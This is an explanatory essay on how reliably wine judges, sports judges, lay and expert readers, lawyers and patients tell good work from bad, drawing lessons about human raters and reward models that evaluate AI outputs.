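This is hard to reconcile with gold medals that look independent from one competition to the next. One possible explanation is that judges on a panel taste from the same bottle at about the same time, so the wine has had the same exposure to air and is at the same temperature. If they also taste in the same order, they will all be tempted to overrate a refreshing wine that follows sweet ones. Such shared errors raise agreement within a panel but not its agreement with panels elsewhere.

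Bodington's test for judges has a related weakness. It rewards agreement with other judges, so someone with excellent but unusual taste could fail, while someone who makes the same mistakes as everyone else would pass.

If quality is partly a matter of taste, one judge can love oak and another hate it without either being wrong. Repeated samples help to separate taste from noise, because differences in taste cannot explain why a judge disagrees with their own earlier verdict. Suppose two judges' ratings correlate at 0.35, and each judge's ratings of the same wines on two occasions correlate at 0.5. The standard correction divides the agreement between judges by the geometric mean of their reliabilities, which gives 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Without noise, the two would agree fairly closely, so most of their disagreement comes from inconsistency. If they correlated at 0.1 instead, the corrected figure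 would be only 0.2, which would suggest that they really do like different wines.

An AI company could run the same test on the people who compare its models' outputs by showing each rater the same pair of answers twice, some time apart. This would reveal how much of the disagreement among raters is noise, even if nobody knows which answer is better.

### What untrained drinkers notice

Most wine drinkers are not judges, and for them price is the obvious sign of quality. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether people enjoy expensive wine more when they don't know the price, in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people serving them knew anything about a wine except its color. The tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or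 great before discussing it with anyone.

On average, people liked the more expensive wines slightly less, but price explained only about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. Tasters without training rated a wine that cost ten times as much about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while the 12% with some training, such as a sommelier course, rated it about seven points higher. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the positive relationship among trained tasters was not quite significant by the usual standard.

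These results mostly concern cheap wine. When Goldstein and colleagues removed the cheapest and most expensive tenths, the remaining wines, which received about 80% of the ratings, cost $6 to $15. The contrast between trained and untrained tasters was stronger in this range, but the data include few of the expensive wines that collectors buy.

Price is also a doubtful ground truth because it depends on scarcity and reputation. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that good ratings from the critic Robert Parker raised the price of Bordeaux wines. If prices follow experts' opinions, people who have learned to taste like experts will prefer wines that cost more.

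A taster may also notice a difference without liking the supposedly better wine. Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments in which Weil gave people three glasses, two of them with the same wine, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The two wines were either a good and a bad vintage or a producer's reserve and regular bottlings, and one cost about ten times as much as the other. People picked correctly 41% of the time for the vintages and 40% for the bottlings, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

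These scores are low partly because the odd-one-out test is unusually hard. Tasters don't know what kind of difference to look for, so they have to compare all three glasses. By the standard formula for this test, 40% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9. People with that d′ who had to pick the better of two wines would be right about 73% of the time, if the difference they tasted was one of quality. But only about half of those who found the odd glass preferred the more prestigious wine. This suggests that people could taste some difference without experiencing it as a difference in quality, though the evidence is weaker because many of them had probably found the odd glass by guessing.

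A Swiss experiment had a similar result. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (2021), Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues served three Italian reds costing 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs to 140 visitors at a university open night. Visitors rated the more expensive wines as more intense, even without seeing prices, but not as more pleasant, although a well-known critic had given the most expensive one 98 points out of 100 and nobody had rated the cheapest.

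Noticing that two outputs differ and knowing which one is better are separate skills for overseers too. A person might see that two legal memos treat a precedent differently but have no idea which treatment is correct.

### False prices and places of origin

Werner and colleagues also put false prices on some glasses. People found the 10-franc wine more pleasant when it was priced at 40 francs, but their ratings of the 65-franc wine did not change when it was priced at 16 francs. Price had no effect on how intense the wines seemed.

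An earlier laboratory study by Plassmann and colleagues, which Werner and colleagues summarize, found that both raising and lowering the stated price affected ratings. Twenty people sipped wine through a tube inside a brain scanner, and they rated it as more pleasant when the stated price was higher, whatever it really cost. A higher stated price also went with more activity in a part of the brain associated with pleasure, so the tasters may have reported their enjoyment accurately. They would have been mistaken only if they thought the wine alone had caused it.

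It isn't clear whether high or low prices have the bigger effect. *Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2020), a small pilot experiment without deception, found that a $5 price tag lowered ratings more than a $50 tag raised them, the reverse of the Swiss pattern. *Make wine shine* (Masset and Raub, 2022) used some deception in three experiments that altered what tasters expected from a wine's price, expert rating and prestige. The experimenters sometimes served the same wine several times without saying so, and sometimes gave tasters false information. None of the tasters noticed the manipulation.

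A wine's place of origin can influence tasters in the same way as its price. Ashton (2014), in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey*, compared red wines from New Jersey with reds from California, a more famous wine region. When tasters knew only the color, neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed one state's wines more than the other's. In a third study, Ashton told tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which ones. They gave lower ratings to the wines they believed were from there.

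Believing that a wine came from New Jersey may have made it taste worse. But if tasters had to guess where each wine came from, they may instead have disliked a wine first and then concluded that it was from New Jersey. The price experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned the price of each glass.

Being misled by a false label also doesn't show that someone can't taste. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* compares tasting to combining information from the glass with the drinker's expectations. In an experiment by Pineau and colleagues, students who couldn't see the wines' color, but hadn't been misled about it, did much better than chance at ranking the wines by how strongly they tasted of berries.

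Goldstein and colleagues' results suggest that price is a nearly useless guide to the taste for untrained drinkers choosing between a $6 and a $15 bottle. They would do better to ignore price, but the experiments suggest that they find this hard.

### Spotting faults and ranking excellence

Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about those they liked. Dunning similarly reported that people agreed on who had done worst on logic tests but not on who had done best. If this pattern holds generally, overseers could reliably reject bad work even when they can't rank good work.

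Wine judges may agree more readily about bad wines than about excellent ones. One serious fault, such as a smell of vinegar or damp cardboard, is enough to ruin a wine, and most experienced tasters recognize these smells. An excellent wine has to combine many qualities, and judges may weigh them differently.

But the medal groups could produce the same pattern without any difference in judges' ability, because "no award" covers every score below 80 while silver covers only five points. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, whose scores for any wine have a standard deviation of 3, tastes three hidden samples of each wine. If a poor wine averages 74, all three samples will get no award 93% of the time. If a good wine averages 87, all three will land in the same medal group only 22% of the time. The judge looks much more consistent on the poor wine, even though the scores vary equally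 for both. Comparing the spread of the raw scores would be a fairer test, although a scale that ends just below the worst wines would still reduce the spread of their scores.

Evidence from other fields further limits the asymmetry. The Python programmers described earlier accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, and the Australians who watched financial advisers had more trouble rejecting bad advice than recognizing good advice. In both cases, people had to work out what was wrong. A programmer, for example, has to think of the particular list on which an assertion fails, whereas a taster can notice vinegar without understanding winemaking.

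Faults that people can perceive directly therefore seem easier to judge than excellence. An overseer can probably recognize and reject a garbled translation or a web page that doesn't load, but is much less likely to catch a wrong assumption in the middle of a fluent report, because the error may not make the report unpleasant to read.

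## Judging records and viewer experiments in sport

Gymnastics judges look for faults such as bent knees or a step on landing, and the rules fix the deduction for each one. This part of their task is closer to spotting errors than to recognizing excellence. But they also have to rank performances above their own level. Nearly all international judges used to be gymnasts, and most could not perform the routines they score, so they are adjacent experts.

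Sport also allows a comparison between measured and judged results. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes how Salomon and Waguespack arranged sports by how much officials' opinions affect the result, from track and field, where they play no role, through basketball, where officials influence the score by calling fouls, to figure skating, where officials decide almost everything. Countries that had long dominated a sport benefited from their reputation when judging was subjective. Many federations also publish each judge's marks, so researchers can follow one judge through hundreds of performances.

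### How far judges depart from the panel

Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, developed a way for the International Gymnastics Federation to assess its judges. They used about 118,000 marks for 18,500 performances at 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics. Most of the marks were for execution, which judges score from 0 to 10 separately from the routine's difficulty.

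Nobody knows a routine's true quality, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median of the available marks as the ground truth. A judge's error is the judge's mark s minus the median c. To compare errors on different routines, they divided each error by σ(c), the standard deviation of errors on routines of that quality:

m = (s − c) / σ(c).

A judge's overall score is the square root of the average of m². A perfect judge gets 0, and a judge with errors of typical size gets about 1. Suppose one judge gives 5.3 to a routine worth 5.0 and another gives 9.9 to a routine worth 9.6. Both are off by 0.3, but if σ is 0.3 for the weaker routine and 0.1 for the better one, the first judge's m is 1 and the second's is 3.

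This method measures reliability more directly than validity. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge that a judge who is right when the rest of the panel is wrong will look inaccurate. And if the whole panel overrates a famous gymnast by the same amount, the method detects no error.

Judges' errors were larger on the pommel horse than on the vault or the floor. The federation thinks it highly unlikely that pommel horse judges are less competent, so the event itself is probably harder to judge. Group routines in rhythmic gymnastics were also harder to judge than individual ones, perhaps because judges had to watch several people at once.

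The federation had trouble picking out the better judges. It selected "reference judges" by hand and gave their marks extra influence when they disagreed with the panel. In artistic gymnastics, these judges were not detectably more accurate than ordinary panel members, whom organizers chose at random from an accredited pool. In the other disciplines, they were either no better or less accurate.

Training and workload may matter more. In artistic gymnastics, female judges' marks were about 15% more accurate than male judges' marks. The male judges have more types of apparatus to learn and receive less training. The gap was smaller in trampoline, where male and female judges have the same training and judge the same events.

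### Precision near the top of the scale

Judges agreed much more closely about excellent gymnastics routines than about poor ones. In artistic gymnastics, the variance of their errors fell almost linearly as quality rose.

A simple model of missed faults produces the same pattern. Suppose every fault carries a 0.3-point deduction and each judge independently notices 80% of the faults. The standard deviation of the marks would be 0.12 for a routine with one fault, 0.24 for one with four and 0.36 for one with nine. The variance is proportional to the number of faults, so better routines are easier to mark because they contain fewer faults to miss. In this model, judges can be very precise about excellent routines without any special ability to recognize excellence.

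Heiniger and Mercier (2018) extended the analysis to eight sports in a companion paper, also called *Judging the Judges*. In every sport except dressage, judges disagreed most about mediocre performances and less as quality approached perfection. In diving, trampoline and snowboarding, they also agreed closely about the worst performances, many of which included a fall or an aborted routine. Gymnasts rarely get marks that low, so the gymnastics data mostly show judges agreeing more as performances improve.

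Some of the agreement at the top could come from judges' reluctance to stand out. *Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007) found that judges at the 2001 to 2003 World Figure Skating Championships adjusted their marks to reach a certain level of agreement with the panel. Mercier and Heiniger also cite an experiment in which gymnastics judges gave more similar marks when they learned what the others had given. If judges all expect a star to receive a high mark, they may agree without having seen the performance any more clearly.

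Even when judges really are more precise at the top, they may find the best athletes harder to rank because those athletes perform at more similar levels. Suppose judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for weak routines and 0.1 for excellent ones. A single judge would correctly order two weak routines that are 0.6 apart about 92% of the time, but two excellent routines that are 0.1 apart only 76% of the time. Mercier and Heiniger make a similar point about the vault, where judges are accurate but many gymnasts perform the same jumps about equally well.

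The federation used to assess judges partly by whether they ranked the best gymnasts correctly. Mercier and Heiniger tested this by simulating 1,000 average judges marking the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at Rio. When they gave extra weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, one unlucky error could make a good judge do badly, and erratic judges could do well by luck. The federation has since stopped using rankings to assess its judges.

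In dressage, in which riders guide horses through set movements, judges disagreed more the further performances rose above average. Heiniger and Mercier think the simplest explanation is that judges have different ideas of what a very good performance looks like. The sport's governing body describes dressage in terms of elegance and beauty. But in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics, judges' artistry marks agreed more closely as performances improved, in almost the same way as their execution marks.

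### Reputation, order and nationality

Experiments suggest that judges are more easily influenced than one judge claims in Skate Canada's *Ask an Expert*. The judge says that a skater's reputation does not affect marks at all and that skating order makes no difference.

Findlay and Ste-Marie tested the effect of reputation with videos of 14 women's short programs. *The name game*, Findlay's thesis on the experiment, reports that judges who knew a skater ranked her higher on average than judges who did not, and gave her higher marks for both technical merit and artistic impression. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they identified the skaters' moves or in how much they deducted for errors. The judges seem to have noticed much the same mistakes but thought better of a familiar skater's performance overall.

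Recent results can have a similar influence. In figure skating, first-round results affect when people skate in the second round, so judges can see from the order who did well. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* compares skaters just above and just below the cutoffs that affect this order, and finds that judges relied on first-round scores despite instructions not to. A skater's earlier score is useful evidence of ability, but it already counts towards the final result, so judges who let it influence the second mark are counting it twice.

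Gymnastics coaches traditionally put their weakest athletes first and their best last, so judges may expect each routine to be better than the last. Sports Illustrated's *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984) describes analyses by Scheer and Ansorge in which scores rose during a meet and a gymnast's place in the team order influenced the judges. Rising scores alone don't show bias, because the later gymnasts might really be better. In an experiment that avoided this problem, ten certified judges scored the same videotaped routines twice, 48 hours apart, with the first and fifth gymnasts of each team switched between sessions. These gymnasts received significantly higher scores when they appeared fifth.

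Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, ran a similar test with 48 judges and videos of a men's team competition. The order affected scores only in some cases, depending on the difficulty of the judging task. In those cases, the bias came partly from mental shortcuts and partly from how judges perceived individual elements of the routine. Biased perception is harder to correct than the reputation effect in skating, because a judge who expects a good routine may not notice its faults.

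Expectations may not be the only cause of order effects. Early in a competition, judges don't know how good the remaining athletes will be, so they may avoid very high and very low marks to leave room for later athletes. Fasold et al. (2015) discussed this explanation and tested a way to prevent order effects among experienced handball coaches in a talent-scouting exercise. A weak gymnast who goes first would help distinguish the two explanations, because a judge who is saving the extreme marks would be too generous, while a judge who expects the first gymnast to be weak would not.

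Favoritism towards compatriots is easier to measure, because judges from other countries mark the same performance. *Assessing Judging Bias* (Emerson, Seltzer and Lin, 2009) found this bias in diving at the 2000 Olympics and suggested it might have affected the medals. Osório's *Judgement and Ranking* proposed a correction that reduces the influence of judges who seem biased. But weighting judges by their consistency changes the diving scores too little to clearly justify different medals.

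The size of the bias varies by sport. An analysis by Lev Akabas for the sports outlet Sportico found that 30 of 36 judges favored their own country's figure skaters in the short programs at the 2026 Winter Olympics. On average, judges gave skaters from their own country 1.93 more points than other judges did in the short program and 3.34 more in the long program. In a simple average of nine judges' scores, an extra 3.34 points from one judge would raise a skater's score by about 0.37.

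*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analyzes 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. Until 2018, judges scored skiers from their own country an average of 0.37 points higher, out of 100, than the other judges did for the same run. This difference is about a sixth of the usual spread among judges' scores for a run. It would raise a five-judge panel's average by 0.07 points, which could matter only in a very close contest.

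Average national bias can be small even when a few judges are very biased. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) found that some judges favored their compatriots by two to three times the typical judging error. South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics showed much more national bias on average than Dutch judges, but both groups had good and bad judges. A judge who favors compatriots may be dishonest or may sincerely prefer the style taught at home, and the motive cannot be determined from the marks.

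### Untrained viewers and trained judges

Untrained viewers' judgments can also depend on who is performing. In *Gender information and perceived quality*, Gomez-Gonzalez, Dietl and colleagues (2024) showed each of 613 people ten clips of goals from elite men's and women's football and asked them to rate the players' performance from 1 to 5. One group saw ordinary videos, while the other saw videos with the players' bodies blurred so that viewers could not tell men from women.

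In the University of Zurich's *Women's Soccer*, viewers rated the men's performances higher than the women's when they could see the players, but the ratings did not differ significantly when the players were blurred. The researchers conclude that the quality of women's play does not explain the low demand for women's football, though the experiment is too limited to support that. Every clip ended in a goal, so viewers saw only successful plays, and the blurring may have hidden differences in movement as well as the players' sex. The experiment is better evidence that knowing a player's sex affects ratings than that the performances were equally good. It also had no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show whether viewers could recognize the better play.

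Plessner and Schallies (2005), in *Judging the cross on rings*, compared judges with laypeople on a task with a measurable answer. In the cross, the gymnast hangs from two rings with both arms stretched out to the sides. Forty gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople looked at photographs taken from different angles and estimated how far the arms deviated from horizontal. The judges were much more accurate, and doing a second task at the same time affected the laypeople's estimates but not theirs. But the judges made more errors as the camera moved away from a frontal view, so their experience did not fully correct for a poor viewing angle.

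Trained judges also know where to look. Mercier and Heiniger summarize research by Diane Ste-Marie and others that compared novice and expert gymnastics judges. Novices looked down at their scoring sheets much more often and missed errors while doing so. International judges were better at anticipating what would happen next and at noticing errors in their peripheral vision. Those who had been gymnasts also drew on their own experience of the movements. This suggests that having done a similar task can help people judge it, even if they never did it as well as the person they are judging.

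Training didn't stop surf judges from being influenced by an obvious surface cue, the surfer's celebration after a ride. For *Claims in Surfing*, researchers collected videos of competition rides that ended with a celebration and showed them, with and without the celebration, to 110 laypeople and 41 surf judges. Both groups rated the performances higher when they saw the celebration. Surfers may be more likely to celebrate after a good ride, but the ride was the same in both versions, so the celebration should not have changed the ratings.

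People may sometimes rely on surface cues less than they appear to. *Mirror mirror on the wall* (2023) found that many kinds of attributes predicted how people judged dancers, but only dance-specific attributes still helped to predict the judgments when all the attributes were considered together. The others may have seemed important only because they tended to accompany good dancing.

Coaches and scouts face a harder task than judges, because they have to predict how well a young player will eventually perform. Later results should be a good ground truth, but they usually exist only for the players a team selected. Suppose scouts' ratings correlate at 0.5 with later performance among all candidates, and the team signs only the top 10%. Among the players it signs, the correlation would be only about 0.23 because those players' ratings are so similar, which would make the scouts look much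 worse than they are.

Teams may also give highly rated players better coaching and more time on the field, which would make scouts look better than they are. An AI company that checks only the outputs its overseers approved would have the first problem too, and could underestimate how well the overseers tell good work from bad.

### What scoring rules leave to the judge

Scoring rules can limit the damage from one bad judge. In freeski halfpipe, officials used to average all five judges' scores, but since the 2018/19 season they have used larger panels and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues give the example of a run scored 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. Dropping one 60 and the 42 raises the average from 54.83 to 56.75. This helps if the 42 was a mistake, but it removes the most accurate score if that judge was the only one to notice a serious fault.

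Krumer and colleagues also found that favoritism towards compatriots fell from 0.37 to 0.13 points after the change. They think the new rule made judges more sincere. The evidence is suggestive, since the overall reduction was not statistically significant and officials introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores at about the same time. The estimated bias hardly changed in women's finals. Krumer and colleagues suggest that style and artistry may leave more room for interpretation in women's events, but could not test this.

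After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating officials stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, partly to make vote trading harder. Zitzewitz, in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel increased slightly after the change. Under the new system, a computer also randomly chose nine of the 12 judges whose scores would count, which allows 220 different panels. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes an analysis by John Emerson in which only 50 of those panels would have produced the same ranking.

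More detailed scoring codes specify what judges should look for. In skating, each element now has a base value, and judges add or subtract a grade between −5 and +5 for how well the skater performed it. The base value prevents judges from ignoring a difficult jump, but the criteria for a high grade include whether the jump looked effortless and matched the music. In the reputation experiment, knowing a skater had no detectable effect on deductions for specific errors, but it affected the broader marks. Fixed deductions may therefore offer some protection against the influence of reputation, though Plessner's results show that expectations can also influence which faults judges see.

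Video review can catch faults that judges missed because they blinked or had a poor view. After gymnastics competitions, technical committees use video to determine more accurate scores. Mercier and Heiniger warn that these scores are not fully reliable either, because some committees have only two members, and reviewers may know the original marks or be friends with the judges. Replays also cannot settle what an ambiguous rule means or which deduction applies when a fault falls between two levels.

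Breaking a performance into parts doesn't always solve the problem. Dressage judges disagree about what deserves a 9.0 for a single pirouette, and Heiniger and Mercier note that these disagreements add up over many movements. Suppose a test has 30 movements, and a judge's mark for each is off by about half a point at random. The errors mostly cancel, so the judge's average is off by only about 0.09. But if a judge prefers a flashier style and gives every movement half a point too much, the average will be half a point too high. People who score AI outputs against written criteria can have the same problem if they interpret the criteria differently.

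## Blind comparisons of AI and human work by lay and expert readers

Researchers now ask readers to compare a text by an AI with one by a trained person without telling them which is which. Expert and lay readers often disagree about which is better. In some fields, only expert opinion could show who is mistaken, so there is no independent way to check whether the experts are right.

### Imitations of fifty authors

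For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages by an author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what to write about, and wrote up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 got the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers without graduate training in writing then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work. Judges chose either the better-written passage or, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to its style.

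Chakrabarty and colleagues report readers' choices as odds ratios. A text's odds are the chance that readers choose it divided by the chance that they don't. The odds ratio is the odds for the AI text divided by the odds for the human text. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they preferred the AI text.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
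| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| Trained writers | Which is closer in style? | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers | Which is closer in style? | 1.06 | 16.65 |

These ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than the percentages do. Every vote for one text is a vote against the other, so a group that picks the AI text 58% of the time gets a ratio of (0.58/0.42)/(0.42/0.58), or about 1.9. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means the trained readers picked the prompted AI's text roughly a quarter of the time, and 1.82 means the general readers picked it about 57% of the time.

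The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. For quality, κ was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If both options were equally popular, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on 54%. The general readers therefore slightly preferred AI as a large group, but agreed little about particular passages.

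The last column of the table shows the results after fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages it would have to imitate. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing. For quality, the trained readers chose it 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The trained readers' κ for quality rose to 0.67, so they weren't just guessing once the usual signs of AI writing had gone.

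*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a follow-up by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), used the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges and counted the majority verdict on each pair. With prompted models, the experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. But with only 90 pairs, the study could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The larger group of general readers in 2025 also still favored the AI by a reliably wider margin than the experts did.

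The human writers were at some disadvantage because they were paid $75 to imitate someone else in a short passage. The results don't show that either group of readers would prefer an AI's novel to one these writers wrote in their own voices.

### What each kind of reader rewards

The judges also had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges tended to praise a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One, comparing two imitations of David Foster Wallace, complained about unbearably long sentences, although Wallace is famous for them. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed the narrator's perspective and what the imagery contributed.

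Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences without relying on what readers said about themselves. They took 1,471 stories that 101 readers had rated in five earlier studies, measured 17 features of each text, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's choices. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices.

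One group, mostly lay readers, gave the most weight to sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and readability, and seemed to like elaborate prose as long as it was easy to read. The other group, mostly critics and professional writers, cared more about variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone. The stories that experts favored were less cheerful on average and had less smooth transitions between sentences. Prose that lay readers think flows well may therefore seem predictable to experts.

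In these studies, the share of choices favoring AI ranged from 58% among business students to 2% among literary experts. Readers' tastes can't explain all of this difference. The business students compared AI texts with the work of average writers, whereas the experts compared them with stories from *The New Yorker*. The studies also used different AI models. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that lay and expert readers differ, because both groups judged the same pairs.

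### Whether the experts are right about fiction

The trained readers' agreement shows that their judgments were fairly reliable, but people who attended similar writing programs may have learned the same taste. They also came from the same group of 28 as the people who wrote the human passages, so they may have recognized and rewarded what their programs teach. There is no outcome to check their judgments against. A general reader who enjoys the plainer passage more is right about which one they enjoyed, and if the aim is to please the people who buy books, their preference may be the better standard. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers chose the AI passages 54% of the time.

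Still, the experts were responding to something in the text. They tended to dislike prompted AI passages more when software could detect them more easily, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. Readers recognize a phrase as a cliché only after seeing it many times, and general readers made only about 18 judgments each on average. They might come to share the experts' dislike after reading hundreds of AI passages, which would matter to a company that trains its models on readers' first impressions.

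The question about style comes closer to having a right answer, because readers could compare both imitations with the original. A model trained on everything an author wrote should have an advantage, and both groups chose its imitations by a wide margin, general readers even more often than experts. But when the models were only prompted, general readers saw no difference in style where the experts saw a large one. If the experts were right that there was a difference, having the original to compare with seems to have been enough for untrained readers only when the difference was big.

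The experts became less sure of their standard after Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed 21 of the writers which of their preferred passages were by AI. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and picked the easier text over the more original one, and many were no longer confident that they could tell excellent AI writing from human writing. If expert taste is the ground truth, it's unclear whether to use the experts' blind verdicts or their second thoughts, which may reflect more careful reading or just discomfort at having preferred AI writing.

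### Lawyers and built-in differences in quality

Researchers can avoid relying on taste by creating the difference in quality deliberately. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as analyzing a court order or drafting a checklist for closing a deal. They asked it for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the documents. On some tasks they compared the documents in pairs, and on others they scored each document with a rubric, a list of criteria and points that legal experts had written for that task.

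When the lawyers compared pairs of documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.62. The rubric scores ranked the higher-level document first only 54.2% of the time, close to chance. A comparison took less than two minutes, while filling in a rubric took almost five.

The rubrics gave two documents from different levels the same score in about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. For example, if a criterion is whether a memo mentions a filing deadline, a memo that explains the deadline well scores the same as one that merely states it. Rubrics are still useful for showing where a document gained or lost points. A different set of rubrics might have separated the documents better.

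Combining many lawyers' comparisons almost always recovered the intended order of the three levels. The rank correlation averaged 0.91 across tasks, compared with 0.15 for the combined rubric scores. As in the earlier examples of pooling, modest individual ability was enough because the lawyers tended to prefer the same work.

The built-in levels are an imperfect ground truth because they reflect the quality the model was asked to produce, not the quality of the result. A transactional lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. But when another AI model, GPT-5.4, compared documents meant to be excellent with documents meant to be good, it preferred the former only 69% of the time. Even a perfect judge might therefore have disagreed with the intended order fairly often.

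Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the document meant to be better about 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years' experience did so only 56% of the time. It is hard to tell whether the senior lawyers were worse at the task or had good reasons to reject documents that were supposed to be excellent. There were only seven of them, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

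### What happened when the weaker document was longer

The documents from higher levels were almost always longer. Someone with no legal knowledge who always picked the longer document would have recovered the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more than the lawyers did. Even a mild preference for longer documents would have put the lawyers above chance, so length could explain their success.

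But they weren't just picking the longer document, since they rejected it about a third of the time. They also didn't do consistently better when the difference in length was larger. They chose the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs closest in length and 65.7% of the time in the quarter furthest apart. This is some evidence that length wasn't their main cue, unless they noticed only which document was longer and not by how much.

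Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept the excellent document from a pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, for example, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, now with the rewritten documents. The share of choices favoring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

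If length had been the lawyers' only cue, the share should have dropped to 29.7%, the mirror image of the original result. If they had ignored length, it should have stayed at about 70%. Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of each with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage due to everything except length and L is the advantage due to length, both in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

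This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length, though the margin of error is wide and the share could be anywhere from 43% to 94%. If both documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time, which is a d′ of only 0.25.

Preferring longer documents can be reasonable, because a longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. Some of the rewritten documents may therefore have become better than the excellent ones, while others may have been padded to reach the required length. The experiment shows that length, or something that comes with it, changed the lawyers' choices, but nobody independently assessed the new versions, so it's unknown how often those changes were mistakes.

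If people's choices depend heavily on length and obvious errors, a model trained on those choices may learn little else. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, after removing texts with errors and trying to avoid large differences in length. The standard kind of reward model agreed with trained annotators on only 52.7% of pairs. The best model of a newer kind, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, agreed with them on 81.8% of the English pairs, so the annotators' preferences were somewhat predictable.

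The figure for standard models is less certain than it looks. Two of the four models have nearly identical English scores in every genre, which may be a copying error. The preferred and rejected texts were also imperfectly matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length.

### Medical answers that can be wrong

In medicine, a reader's preference can conflict with their health as well as with an expert's taste, since an answer they like may lead them to delay treatment. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians label the accuracy of 150 answers by GPT-3, an early language model. They then showed laypeople some of these answers alongside answers that doctors had written on a health website, without saying who wrote which.

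The laypeople judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The first two figures give a d′ of about 0.5 for telling high-accuracy AI answers from low-accuracy ones. This limited ability gave them little protection, because they still accepted most of the low-accuracy answers.

They also found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI was accurate. One patient asked if lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described how to drain it. The AI said in one sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader without medical knowledge can see which answer is simpler but has little basis for deciding which is true.

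The physicians' labels may have been too harsh, though, so some of the answers that laypeople were supposedly wrong to accept may have been adequate. An AI answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the four verdicts on it were "maybe" or worse, so a low-accuracy answer wasn't necessarily false. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' answers too, and they gave the AI's answers significantly lower marks than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of any answer, found no significant difference between the two.

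In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of newer chatbots, ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers to patients' questions. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. An overseer who rewarded clarity would have pushed ChatGPT away from accuracy, at least on these questions.

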